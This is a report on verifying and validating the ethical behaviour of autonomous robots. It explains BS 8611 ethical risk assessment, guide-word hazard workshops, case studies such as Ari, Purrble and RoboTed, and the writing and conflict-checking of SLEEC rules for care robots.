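# Verification and Validation of Ethical Behaviour in Autonomous Robots

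## Ethical hazards in robots and the ways of checking for them

Verification and validation of ethical behaviour is the branch of robotics concerned with checking that an autonomous robot, one that chooses some of its own actions, treats people acceptably. Both terms come from general engineering, where verification compares a system with its specification and validation compares it with its users' needs. When applied to ethics, they cover problems that ordinary robot safety leaves aside, such as deception, loss of privacy and misplaced trust.

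*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) considers what might go wrong if Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, worked as an assistant in someone's home. The paper assumes that Ari has three functions. At a set time, Ari goes to its user and reminds them to take medication. If the user's activity and facial expression suggest loneliness, Ari offers to set up a video call with a relative. If the user hasn't moved for a long time, Ari proposes stretching exercises, watches the user do them and gives feedback.

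Ari could do all of this and still cause harm, even if it never physically hurt anyone. It has to watch the user's face to detect loneliness, and a user who once agreed to that may forget it is happening. Someone who always waits for Ari to arrange the call may lose the ability or initiative to arrange one. If Ari treats a contented person as lonely, that person may begin to doubt their own feelings. The exercise coaching could lead a user to believe, wrongly, that Ari has medical authority. The robot's shape can also mislead people into assuming that its cameras are behind its "eyes" or that its arms can lift things.

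These are informed guesses. The paper's five authors were the only participants in the workshop that produced them, and nobody lived with the robot. The workshop's results don't indicate how often any of these harms would occur.

### Ethical harm, hazard and risk

Safety standards for robots mostly concern bodily injury. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, says in its consumer brochure *Personal care robots* that the relevant safety standard, BS EN ISO 13482, does not cover ethical issues. The brochure's examples of what manufacturers should assess include battery charging, collisions and falls. A systematic review, *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), lists this concentration on physical harm as itself an ethical hazard, because robots in therapy affect people mainly through social contact. *Humanoid Factors* (2026)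 notes that erratic behaviour can burden people emotionally and cognitively even when it causes no physical harm.

The vocabulary for these problems comes largely from BS 8611, BSI's guide to the ethical design and application of robots. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues quote its three central definitions in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. An ethical harm is anything that is likely to damage people's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is "a potential source of ethical harm". Ethical risk is the probability that ethical harm will occur, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard.

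The first definition, read literally, describes a cause of damage, which makes it hard to distinguish from the second. It is clearer to treat ethical harm as the damage itself. In Ari's case, loss of privacy is a hazard, and the anxiety or humiliation that a watched person may feel is a harm. The risk depends on how long Ari watches each day and how intrusively.

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group is the largest and includes deception, loss of trust, addiction to robots and loss of employment. Physical hazards also count as ethical hazards, since most things that can injure a person can also frighten them. The perception of danger is enough, so a near miss that leaves someone shaken has caused ethical harm.

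The list omits two of the hazards that Menon and colleagues identified for Ari: the erosion of a user's confidence in their own feelings, and a change in what the user associates with socialising. The second arises because Ari suggests socialising only as a remedy for a bad mood, and a user might gradually come to see it that way.

### Ethical risk assessment

Ethical risk assessment applies an established safety procedure to this wider class of harms. Winfield and colleagues describe three stages:

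1. Identify and analyse the hazards.
2. Judge how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be, and whether it is acceptable.
3. Decide what to change in order to remove or reduce the risk.

The first stage depends heavily on imagination, and EHAZOP is one way to structure it. Menon and colleagues adapted it from HAZOP, a hazard and operability study long familiar in safety engineering. Participants apply a guide word (more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition or never) to a function of the robot. Each guide word represents a way the robot might depart from what its user expects. Applying "more" to the offer of a video call, for example, prompts the group to imagine Ari interrupting too often, and then a user who takes the interruptions for friendship and comes to prefer Ari's company to other people's. The group recorded 21 applications of hazards to Ari this way, though they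 had time to cover only two of the three functions, some of the guide words and parts of the robot's physical design.

Winfield and colleagues took Purrble, a commercial plush toy that helps children calm themselves, through all three stages. The toy vibrates like a racing heart, and the vibration slows when the child strokes it. They identified dependence as one hazard, because a child who relies on Purrble may become more anxious when the battery dies or a sibling has the toy. They rated this risk as medium and proposed a low-battery indicator and limits on playing time. They gave a low rating to the risk that a child would feel obliged to look after the toy, because its designers had already kept it from being too needy. They had no privacy concerns, since Purrble has no network connection and stores no data.

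The toy Purrble might disturb relationships within a family, a risk the assessors rated as low, medium or high depending on the household. Such indirect hazards are hard to find from the BS 8611 list alone. Winfield and colleagues credit the team's mix of disciplines, which included psychology, ethics and robotics, with finding them.

Mitigation can also mean removing a feature. For RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear, the same team recommended removing the function that let parents use it as a child minder. RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous environments, recommends including ethical hazards in the ordinary hazard assessment from the start, because they are harder to correct once they are built into the finished system. It gives the example of bias hidden in a machine-learning component's training data,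 which then affects all of the system's decisions.

The second stage is the weakest because there are no agreed measures for overtrust (relying on a robot more than its abilities justify) or for a child's excessive dependence on a toy. A rating of "medium" is therefore the assessors' opinion. Winfield and colleagues accept that the process is subjective and may miss risks. They advise design teams to consult potential users and psychologists or social scientists, and to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

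BS 8611 offers two rough thresholds. Designers should bring ethical risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a human doing the same thing. The second threshold is easier to apply to some tasks than to others. Carers can remind someone to take a tablet, so it is fairly easy to ask whether Ari does so less tactfully. But few carers watch a person's face all day for signs of loneliness, so there is hardly any human equivalent to compare with that function.

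### Verification and validation

Someone must check that a mitigation works before people can rely on it. *Verification and validation*, a chapter of the UK government's project delivery guidance, describes two purposes for such checks. Verification confirms that a solution complies with its specified design, while validation establishes that it addresses the right problem and is likely to meet its users' needs where they will use it. According to the guidance, a solution that meets its specification has little value if the design does not suit its users.

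Verification addresses the question "Are we building the system right?" and validation addresses "Are we building the right system?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes these questions to Barry Boehm, writing in 1984, and Dixon applies them to robots in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*.

Ari's medication reminder can illustrate the difference. Suppose the specification requires Ari to find its user at eight each morning and speak a reminder aloud. Harm could then come about in several ways:

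- The software is faulty, and on some mornings Ari never sets out. Verification should catch this, because the robot has departed from its specification.
- The software works, but the user's family come to treat the reminder as proof that the user has swallowed the tablet, and they stop checking. The fault lies in how people rely on the robot, and finding it means studying people.
- Ari does exactly what the specification requires, in front of visitors, and so reveals a medical condition that the user wanted to keep private. Here the specification itself is wrong. A perfect result in verification would only confirm that Ari will do this every time.

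In general engineering, validation covers both the second and third of these cases because it checks the requirements as well as the finished machine. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 describes it more narrowly, as a check that a system does what its users expect. Users' expectations can differ from their needs. For example, a lonely user might expect constant company from Ari, get it and be satisfied, but stop telephoning relatives.

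Verification and validation share many techniques. Dixon lists formal verification (mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, has a stated property), simulation and physical testing under verification. The list for validation also includes physical testing, along with test scenarios and trials with users. A physical test of Ari in a furnished flat could therefore serve either purpose. Engineers would be verifying Ari if they timed its arrival against the specification, and validating it if they watched whether the person in the flat understood and welcomed the reminder.

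Robots that make their own decisions are harder to check than most machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a 2024 workshop of specialists, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as still unresolved. The difficulties it lists include physical surroundings that nobody can fully predict and "black-box" components, whose inner workings engineers cannot readily inspect. Both difficulties also apply to checking ethical behaviour, which somebody must first define precisely.

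### BS 8611 and its six methods

BS 8611 was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BSI published it on 30 April 2016 and withdrew it in favour of a new edition on 27 March 2023, according to BSI's catalogue page *BS 8611:2016 Robots and robotic devices* (2016). The standard's intended readers include designers, managers, operators and the integrators who assemble robots into larger systems.

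*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) divides technical standards into five types and notes that products can typically conform to only three: specifications, test methods and practices. BS 8611 is a guideline, one of the other two types, so nobody can claim compliance with it. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a summary on an engineering news site, reports this restriction from the standard's foreword. A manufacturer who follows BS 8611 ends up with a record of hazards, decisions and evidence, which a buyer has to judge on its merits.

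The core of the 2016 edition is a four-page table. Each row lists a hazard, the risk it creates, a mitigation and a way of checking the mitigation. One row concerns a robot that places inappropriate trust in a human. The risk is that a malicious or incompetent person takes control of the robot. The mitigation is to build in a model of appropriate human control, and the suggested checks are software verification and expert guidance.

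Those two checks come from a list of six in clause 7.3. The descriptions below show what each might involve for Ari:

- **User validation:** trials to see whether people understand, operate and respond to Ari as its designers intended.
- **Software verification:** proof, analysis or testing to show that Ari's program does what its specification requires.
- **Expert guidance:** advice from, say, a psychologist on whether repeated prompts about loneliness could do damage.
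- **Economic and social assessment:** a study of effects beyond the user, for instance on the jobs of care workers.
- **Legal assessment:** a review of whether the law allows Ari to record faces in a private home.
- **Compliance tests:** tests against standards that do set requirements, such as BS EN ISO 13482.

The list comes from the 2016 edition. According to BSI's summary page, *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the new edition updated the table of hazards, clause 5 and clause 7 to help users of the standard identify ethical risks better. The page does not name the methods in the revised clause, so it is unclear whether all six remain. In its proposal for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI warned that the suggested mitigations may not be sufficient in every scenario.

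The first two methods correspond most directly to validation and verification. The other four draw on outside judgement or outside rules, and they matter most when the specification is in doubt. Clause 7.3 also cautions that autonomous systems are prone to unexpected behaviour, so assessors should consider why a robot made a decision as well as what it did. Suppose Ari stays silent while its user is praying. It may have recognised the prayer, or its microphone may have failed. Assessors have reason to expect the same tact in future only if Ari recognised the prayer.

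According to Clause 7, one limit on such checks is that assessing a robot for its intended use requires a precise ethical specification, which may be difficult to obtain. To implement "Offer a call when the user is lonely", a programmer needs to know which expressions count as lonely, how long they must last, and how many refusals should make Ari stop asking. Software verification has nothing definite to check until someone settles those questions.

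The second admission is that validating a robot's ethics could well produce different outcomes with different users. Menon and colleagues give the plausible reason that many cultures have customs of temporary seclusion, at certain times of day or stages of life. A user who observes such a custom may find an invitation to socialise disrespectful, while another user may find it kind. A successful trial of Ari with the second user would be poor evidence of how a trial with the first would go.

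## How checking use differs from checking software

Software verification examines a program or a model of it, while user validation examines people using the robot. Purrble, the plush toy that helps children calm themselves, is a small-scale example of this difference because its program is simple.

Winfield and colleagues describe Purrble's program as a counter. A touch on the toy's back adds one point, turning the toy upside down subtracts 20, and the vibration changes with the total. An engineer could check every case, including whether 20 touches make up for turning the toy upside down once, and whether the vibration slows at the right total after any sequence of handling. Those checks would not show whether a child grows calmer while stroking the toy. The evidence for that comes from earlier studies, which suggest that children soothe themselves by soothing Purrble.

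### Claims, evidence and shelf life

A software check can support a universal claim, such as "the robot keeps this rule in every state it reaches", which a single counterexample would refute. Claims about use are mostly about proportions. If one child in thirty found Purrble's racing heartbeat frightening, the robot might still work as intended for the rest, and someone would have to decide whether that rate was acceptable.

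A universal claim covers only what the model contains. Dixon describes a check on Care-O-bot, a "robot butler" in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. An automated proof confirmed that once the robot has scheduled its behaviour for a fridge door left open for more than 30 seconds, it will go to the living room and announce that the door is open. The model contained no person, so the proof did not establish that anyone would be in the living room to hear the announcement, or would close the door.

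Trials with people fill such gaps, but few are ever run. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off between coverage and realism. Formal verification can explore every state of a simplified model, while simulation samples the states of a more detailed one. Experiments with a real robot are the most realistic, but they need volunteers, safety assessments and expensive equipment, which limits how often anyone can repeat them.

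The two checks also call for different people. Software verification requires access to the code or design documents and someone trained to analyse them. A team could do user validation without seeing the code, but it needs participants who resemble the eventual users. A robot's own engineers make poor participants, since they already know what each light and sound means. The team also has duties towards its participants. *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a study for a nursing robot, had an ethics committee's approval and written consent just for focus groups and interviews.

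Results from checking software and checking use go out of date for different reasons. A software result holds until someone changes the program, the hardware or a service the robot depends on. Purrble's makers fix its program permanently onto the circuit board, so a software check on the toy would last, but findings about its use might not. Winfield and colleagues considered the risk that people would use Purrble as a "quick fix", without addressing a child's deeper problems. They rated this risk low because the toy was new to the market, but thought it might rise as more people bought one.

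If a robot learns, the results of checking its software may stay valid for less time than the results of checking its use. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* reports the standard's warning that otherwise identical robots may learn differently and so come to act differently. A software check on one robot may therefore not hold for another, or for the same robot after it has learned more.

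### Two meanings of "user validation"

The literature uses "user validation" and similar phrases in two senses. In one, a team checks whether people operate the robot as its designers intended. For example, *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023), a guide by the consultancy Emergo by UL, describes the main aim for medical devices as correct and safe use by their eventual users.

In the other sense, a team checks whether people find the robot safe, trustworthy or suited to their needs. The Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project, which included the work on Care-O-bot, used this sense. According to Dixon, its experiments with users helped to establish whether participants "indeed view the robots as safe and trustworthy". In the UK Government's project delivery guidance, validation similarly aims to show that users and stakeholders are satisfied. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards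 Moral Autonomous Systems*, focus instead on the requirements, saying that developers should validate that these are what the end users want. Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, in *Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, describe validation in the same way.

Some definitions combine the two senses. The Johner Institute's *verification and validation of medical devices* describes a test of whether specified users can achieve the intended purpose "effectively, efficiently, and satisfactorily". An observer can judge effectiveness and efficiency by watching, but has to ask people whether they were satisfied. BS 8611 describes validation as a check that a system does what its users expect, which fits neither sense exactly. Emergo by UL's objective, by contrast, is to check whether people behave as the manufacturer expects.

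These differences matter because people can be pleased with a robot they are using badly. The family who treat Ari's medication reminder as proof that the tablet was swallowed would probably describe Ari as safe and trustworthy in a questionnaire, even if an observer who counted the tablets left in the box found that some had been missed. A user can also do Ari's stretching exercises correctly and resent doing them.

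High ratings are also poor evidence about the software. Cucco and colleagues note that a humanoid robot's occasional errors can make it more likeable by making it seem more human. Warnings may do little to correct a favourable impression. Charisi and colleagues caution that early marketing can lead customers to place unwarranted trust in a technology even when its manufacturer provides adequate disclaimers and guidelines for use.

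"Trust" also covers several attitudes. In *Ethics and Trust*, a research seminar report (Fisher, List and colleagues, 2019), Bertram Malle separates trust in a robot's capability and reliability from trust in its sincerity and ethics. Andreas Matthias separates trust in a process from trust that the robot shares one's values, and argues that certification can secure only trust in the process. A single trust score would not show which of these attitudes a participant holds.

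The comparison with software verification is more useful when "checking use" means checking how the robot is operated. An observer can compare behaviour with the intended use, much as an engineer compares software with a specification. Satisfaction and perceived safety are also worth measuring, but they do not show whether behaviour matches the intended use.

### Four combinations of software and use

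The imaginary teddy bear RoboTed could go wrong in both ways. It first appeared in *RoboTed* (2020), which Winfield and colleagues later extended. The bear recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It has cameras for eyes and uses a cloud-based chatbot to converse. In child-minder mode, parents can watch, listen and speak through it remotely.

Suppose a manufacturer kept this mode against the assessors' advice and specified that RoboTed must announce when the mode starts, and that the intended use is for parents to look in on a child from another room. The table gives an invented ethical failure for each combination of software and use.

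| | The family use RoboTed as intended | The family use RoboTed in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| **Software conforms to its specification** | RoboTed announces the mode and the child understands. Her parents overhear a visiting friend's family secret, because the specification ignores visitors. | RoboTed announces the mode, but the parents go out and rely on it as a babysitter. The child has no adult in the house. |
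| **Software departs from its specification** | After losing its Wi-Fi connection, RoboTed resumes the mode without an announcement. The child confides in it, believing that her parents cannot hear. | The parents have gone out, and a fault cuts off the sound. Nobody hears the child crying. |

Software that meets its specification can even encourage unintended use. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who learn that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of slowing them down. The cars behave as designed, but the game delays their passengers and might eventually lead someone to disable the safeguard.

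The argument that neither check implies the other runs as follows:

1. One result implies another only if it is impossible for the first to hold while the other fails.
2. Software can conform while people use the robot in unintended ways. RoboTed's program worked when the parents went out, and nothing in it could keep them at home. Successful software verification therefore does not imply successful user validation.
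3. People can use a robot as intended while its software is faulty. The child who relied on the missing announcement was doing what the designers wanted. Successful user validation therefore does not imply successful software verification.
4. Harm can occur when the software conforms and people use the robot as intended, as it did to the visiting friend. Success in both checks therefore does not imply that the robot is ethically acceptable.

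Webster and colleagues observe that written requirements can include assumptions about the user's behaviour, so a manufacturer might try to cover use as well as software by adding such assumptions to the specification. The robot in their study, BERT 2, hands objects to a human co-worker. As Dixon describes the task, BERT 2 should let go only if its sensors indicate, within a time limit, that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling.

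A proof about such a program shows that the robot releases the object if the person takes it in the expected way. Engineers have to watch people to learn how often they do that. Someone who habitually takes things without looking could be left tugging at an object that the robot still holds, even though the program is working correctly.

The two checks are logically independent, but in practice software and use affect each other. A child whose parents once overheard her because of a missed announcement may stop believing the announcements. A trial with real families would also probably expose some software faults, though it would be an inefficient way to find them.

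Neither check can find the problem in the visiting friend's case, because both take the designers' intentions as given. Someone has to question those intentions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports such an exercise, also called validation, in which experts reviewed the ethical rules for an assistive care robot. One rule didn't match its purpose when a user wanted the door closed for privacy but the room was too warm. Under the revised rule, the robot asks what the user prefers before it acts.

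The reviewers were a convenience sample with expertise in logic, formal verification and software engineering, so their approval is weak evidence of what people receiving care would think of the rules. The nursing-robot researchers came closer to finding this out by asking potential users about their ethical concerns. They added the answers to the project's list of risks, then wrote requirements to reduce those risks.

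### RoboTed's mitigations

Winfield and colleagues proposed mitigations for RoboTed but did not sort them by the kind of check each one needs, so the following division is this report's own illustration. Since RoboTed is fictional, nobody has carried out either check.

**Announcing child-minder mode.** A child may be unable to tell whether RoboTed is acting by itself or relaying her parents. She might share something she wants to keep from them or, when they are not listening, tell the bear something she hopes they will hear. The assessors rated this risk as high. They suggested giving a notification when the mode starts and using RoboTed's synthetic voice only when it acts by itself, so that the child hears her parents' own voices in child-minder mode.

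A software check could confirm that every route into the mode triggers the notification and that the synthetic voice stays off until the mode ends. But only a check with children could confirm that a four-year-old takes the notification to mean "Dad can hear me" and still remembers it ten minutes later. She needs to remember because she can't tell from the voices when her parents are listening in silence. Evaluators would also need to observe the parents, because they might wait until she has left the room before switching the mode on.

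**Avoiding language that suggests feelings.** The assessors would design the chatbot to avoid remarks such as "I like you" and "Why are you sad?" to discourage a child from believing that RoboTed has feelings for her. Once someone had decided which remarks to forbid, engineers could test the chatbot with thousands of prompts and count how often it made them, but they would still have to talk to children to find out what they believe.

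Careful wording might not be enough, because people attribute life and emotions to Purrble even though it has no language, only vibrations and squeaks. RoboTed would also turn its face towards the child and respond when she hugged it.

The assessors suggested exploring a "needs to sleep" function as a way to limit obsessive play. A software check could show that RoboTed stops after the set time and that switching it off and on does not reset the timer. Observers would need to watch the child at home to learn whether she then goes back to her family or sits beside the bear waiting for it to wake.

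The function may also undermine the chatbot's careful wording, because a bear that needs sleep sounds like a creature with feelings. Each feature could still pass its own software check. An attentive reviewer might notice the conflict by reading the design, but only children's responses would show whether it matters.

The original assessment calls for early trials with children to find out whether RoboTed frightens them by being almost lifelike, a risk the assessors rated as low. The trials would be more valuable if they also tested how well children understand child-minder mode.

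### When a conforming interface misleads people

Suppose that RoboTed's specification requires a green light while the parents are listening and a red light while they are not. The lights work as specified, but most children take red to mean "recording" and green to mean "safe", so they tell the bear their secrets when their parents are listening. It is unclear whether to call this a fault of software, of use or of specification.

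The fault is best attributed to the specification, because it requires a signal that misinforms the people it is meant for. It is hard to call this a software fault, since the program does what the specification requires. Blaming the children is not much better, because if most people make the same mistake, the design is producing it, whatever law and safety standards call it. Emergo by UL takes a similar view of medical devices, saying that testing with users is likely to uncover flaws in the user interface, which the manufacturer can then correct.

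However, specifications often have several levels. RoboTed's might also include a general requirement that a child can tell when her parents are listening. The lights would then satisfy the detailed requirement but violate the general one, and the designers would have made the error when they derived the first from the second. If the specification mentions only colours, the lights don't violate it. The colours have to change in both cases, but an engineer who only compared the program with the detailed requirement would never discover that they do.

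So a check can reveal a fault that lies outside what it checks. Watching children would reveal this fault, but fixing it means rewriting a requirement. In the table, this case belongs under conforming software and unintended use, with the case of the parents who went out. Its cause is closer to that of the overheard friend case, where the designers had asked for the wrong thing.

The verdict would be less clear if only two children in a hundred misread the lights. Their parents might be able to explain the colours, and changing them could confuse other children. No particular error rate separates a bad design from a good one with a few unusual users. However, BS 8611 limits how far a manufacturer can rely on explanation. According to the 2017 summary, clause 8.1 recognises that some users will be unable to read the instruction book or understand warnings, and calls for care that this does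 not create additional risks. This matters for RoboTed because many of its users would be too young to read.

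## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be checked

A wrong requirement, such as the one for RoboTed's lights, can mislead people, and a missing one leaves engineers with nothing to check the software against. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says that verification depends on precise, consistent and complete requirements, and that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very hard to formulate this way. For example, most carers would know not to start a video call while someone is getting dressed, but few would think to write that down as a requirement.

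Engineers are also used to writing requirements for a narrow range of conditions, but a robot in a home meets visitors and neighbours as well as its user, each with some claim to privacy and respect. Despite the caution in BS 8611 about ethical specifications, researchers have developed methods for writing them. These methods usually start from a list of what could go wrong.

### Finding hazards with guide words

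EHAZOP, which Menon and colleagues first tried on Ari, produces such a list by applying guide words to a robot's functions. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) then tried it with people outside robotics. Thirteen pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield watched a demonstration of Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot, and asked questions. They then assessed the same three functions as the first group. The guide words now included "different", and participants could also apply them to how much the robot does without human direction.

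Suppose a group applies "early" to the exercise coaching and imagines the robot suggesting stretches sooner than the user expects. Someone might point out that the user may be sitting still on purpose. Participants in both workshops observed that cultures value stillness, silence and meditation differently, and they recorded a lack of respect for cultural diversity as a hazard. They also described a slower harm, "cultural flattening", in which a user comes to believe that the robot's prompts reflect a culture they ought to join and loses touch with their own.

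An engineer cannot test software for cultural flattening, but could test a requirement that the robot must not suggest exercise during hours the user has set aside for quiet. The robot would also need a way for the user to set those hours.

The two workshops recorded 16 hazards, although neither had time to cover every guide word and function. Cultural flattening does not appear in the 2023 edition of BS 8611. The pupils noticed the problem of cultural diversity faster than the researchers in the first workshop, which Menon and colleagues attribute partly to the difference in demographics. At the school, 75% of those who answered the question thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. This is weak evidence because no comparison group looked for hazards without guide words.

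Guide words have led to more definite requirements in safety work. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a related set (omission, commission, early, late and value) on MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, with no component at fault. They turned these hazards into safety requirements. For example, an engineer can verify that the robot's workflow allows movement or X-ray exposure only after checks on the patient's posture, the system's readiness and the radiographer's approval.

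### From principles to SLEEC rules

Ethical requirements need a format that lawyers, ethicists and carers can read and a computer can process. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed such a format, the SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. Each rule gives a default response and the exceptions that override it.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain how a team arrives at such rules. Their example is the ALMI robot, a mobile machine with an arm that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The process runs roughly as follows:

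1. List what the robot can sense and do. ALMI can notice a person on the floor, recognise whether they agree to something and call emergency support.
2. Choose the principles that apply, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, with help from ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users.
3. Find a proxy for each principle, meaning something concrete that can stand in for it. ALMI's proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which it can detect through voice recognition.
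4. Write a default rule, look for situations in which it would be wrong, and add exceptions. Repeat until no new concerns come up.

One resulting rule requires ALMI to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, ALMI must not call during those four minutes.

Much of the ethical judgement goes into choosing the proxy. Assent is a reasonable proxy for the autonomy of someone who is awake and can answer, but a poor one for someone who is unconscious, and this rule turned out to have that problem.

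### The order of priority among exceptions

The word "unless" can make a rule ambiguous. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. The sentence allows Ana to join remotely from Rome, although a listener will probably assume that she misses the meeting. SLEEC rules remove the ambiguity by adding "in which case", followed by what the robot must do instead.

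A rule with two exceptions has the form "if C₀ then O₀, unless C₁ in which case O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂". Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation. Troquard and colleagues translate this into three statements of ordinary logic:

- If C₀ is true and C₁ is false, the robot must do O₀.
- If C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, it must do O₁.
- If C₀, C₁ and C₂ are all true, it must do O₂.

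A later exception therefore beats an earlier one, but only when all the earlier ones also hold.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* adopts this translation for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients follow an exercise and diet programme in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules concerns a patient who has stopped exercising during a training session. By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule then lists three exceptions in this order:

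1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
2. If the robot has already encouraged them, it asks through its touchscreen how they want to proceed. They might want a longer rest or some water.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, the robot tells the patient that it is suspending the session and alerts a nurse.

The table applies the rule to a patient due to do ten repetitions. The middle column uses the translation above. The right-hand column uses a different convention, in which the last exception that is true takes precedence, whether or not the earlier ones hold.

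| Situation | Later exceptions need the earlier ones | Last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| Did all ten without encouragement, feels well | Show the next exercise after a minute | Show the next exercise after a minute |
| Stopped at six, no encouragement yet, feels well | Encourage | Encourage |
| Stopped at six after encouragement, feels well | Ask through the touchscreen | Ask through the touchscreen |
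| Stopped at six after encouragement, knee hurts | Suspend and alert a nurse | Suspend and alert a nurse |
| Stopped at six, no encouragement yet, knee hurts | Encourage | Suspend and alert a nurse |
| Did all ten, knee hurts | Show the next exercise after a minute | Suspend and alert a nurse |

The rule's designers intended the result in the fifth row because they wanted the robot to respond in proportion, and to tell a passing lack of motivation from a physical problem before calling a nurse. They add that the robot's basic control software, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe problems. This reasoning fits the last row less well, because a patient who has finished every repetition shows no lack of motivation. A robot that showed this patient another exercise would still obey the rule, so software verification would report no fault.

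Both conventions are in use. Calinescu and colleagues give priority to the "outermost" exception, as in the right-hand column. Troquard and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could bracket the rule this way. A nurse who approved the English wording might have had either version in mind. Someone also has to replace vague words with measurements before software can apply a rule. Another of the nine rules refers to a room that is "too warm", which the formal version defines as 26°C or above.

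### Checking the rules themselves

Rules from several professions can easily contradict one another. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that looks for such faults before anyone builds the robot. It translates the rules into formulas about events and the times at which they happen. A program called a satisfiability checker then searches for a timeline of events that makes a given set of formulas true, or proves that there is none. The tool uses this search to look for five faults:

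- **Vacuous conflict:** a rule that the robot can never apply without breaking some rule. In one example, a request to open the curtains obliges the robot to open them within 30 minutes, while a second rule forbids it to do so for 40. The tool assumes that the rule applies and finds no timeline that obeys the whole set.
- **Situational conflict:** a clash that arises only in some circumstances. The tool searches for a sequence of events that breaks no rule so far but leaves the robot no way to avoid breaking one later.
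- **Redundancy:** a rule that adds nothing. The tool finds no timeline that breaks this rule while obeying all the others.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** rules that prevent something the robot ought to do. People describe the desired behaviour, and the tool finds no timeline that includes it and obeys the rules.
- **Insufficiency:** rules that allow something harmful. People describe the harm, and the tool finds a timeline in which it happens although the robot obeys every rule. It displays that timeline as an example.

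*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving vacuous conflicts before situational ones, because any situation in which a vacuously conflicting rule applies also creates a conflict. It recommends addressing redundancy last, because redundancy is the least serious fault and conflicts can affect it.

ALMI's rule about falls had two of these faults. A separate rule required the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded one minute after a fall and the user did not agree to a call, ALMI had to call by the third minute but was forbidden to call before the fourth. Calinescu and colleagues shortened the ban to one minute to resolve the conflict.

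The second fault was that the rule was too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot could not call for help when the person most needed it. The revised rule bans the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. This also changes the robot's design, because ALMI must now be able to check whether the user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

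Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people to dress and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Engineers worked with an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, among others, to write 233 rules, which they reviewed by hand. The rules contained 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 faults in 233 rules for what appears to be the same work, and does not explain the difference. On either count, the group had agreed on rules that did not work together. The rule-writers were also co-authors of Feng's paper, though none had developed the tool.

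Early users found the tool's reports hard to read. A report on one ALMI conflict displayed 15 sensor values when users needed only three. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the irrelevant values and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved faults faster than with the old version, though some of the improvement came from a new auto-completion feature.

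Feng and colleagues state that the tool misses one class of situational conflict. It also cannot find a gap unless someone has described the harm to look for. For example, a set of rules that required a robot to read out patients' medical records to anyone who asked could be consistent, and the tool would not flag it unless someone had listed the loss of privacy as a concern.

### The expert review of the rehabilitation rules

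People therefore have to judge what the rules say as well as how they fit together. For the rehabilitation robot, two of the authors of *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* interviewed four academic experts one at a time. They asked three questions about each rule:

- Is it correct, and does it effectively prevent or reduce unethical behaviour?
- Does it match the principles assigned to it, such as privacy or autonomy, and are any missing?
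- Do its labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) fit?

At the end they asked whether any rules were missing. They revised the set as the interviews went on, so later experts saw a version that earlier comments had already changed.

The experts generally considered the rules correct but asked for clearer wording. One expert helped add a rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of tiredness while exercising, unless the patient has said they prefer to exercise in silence.

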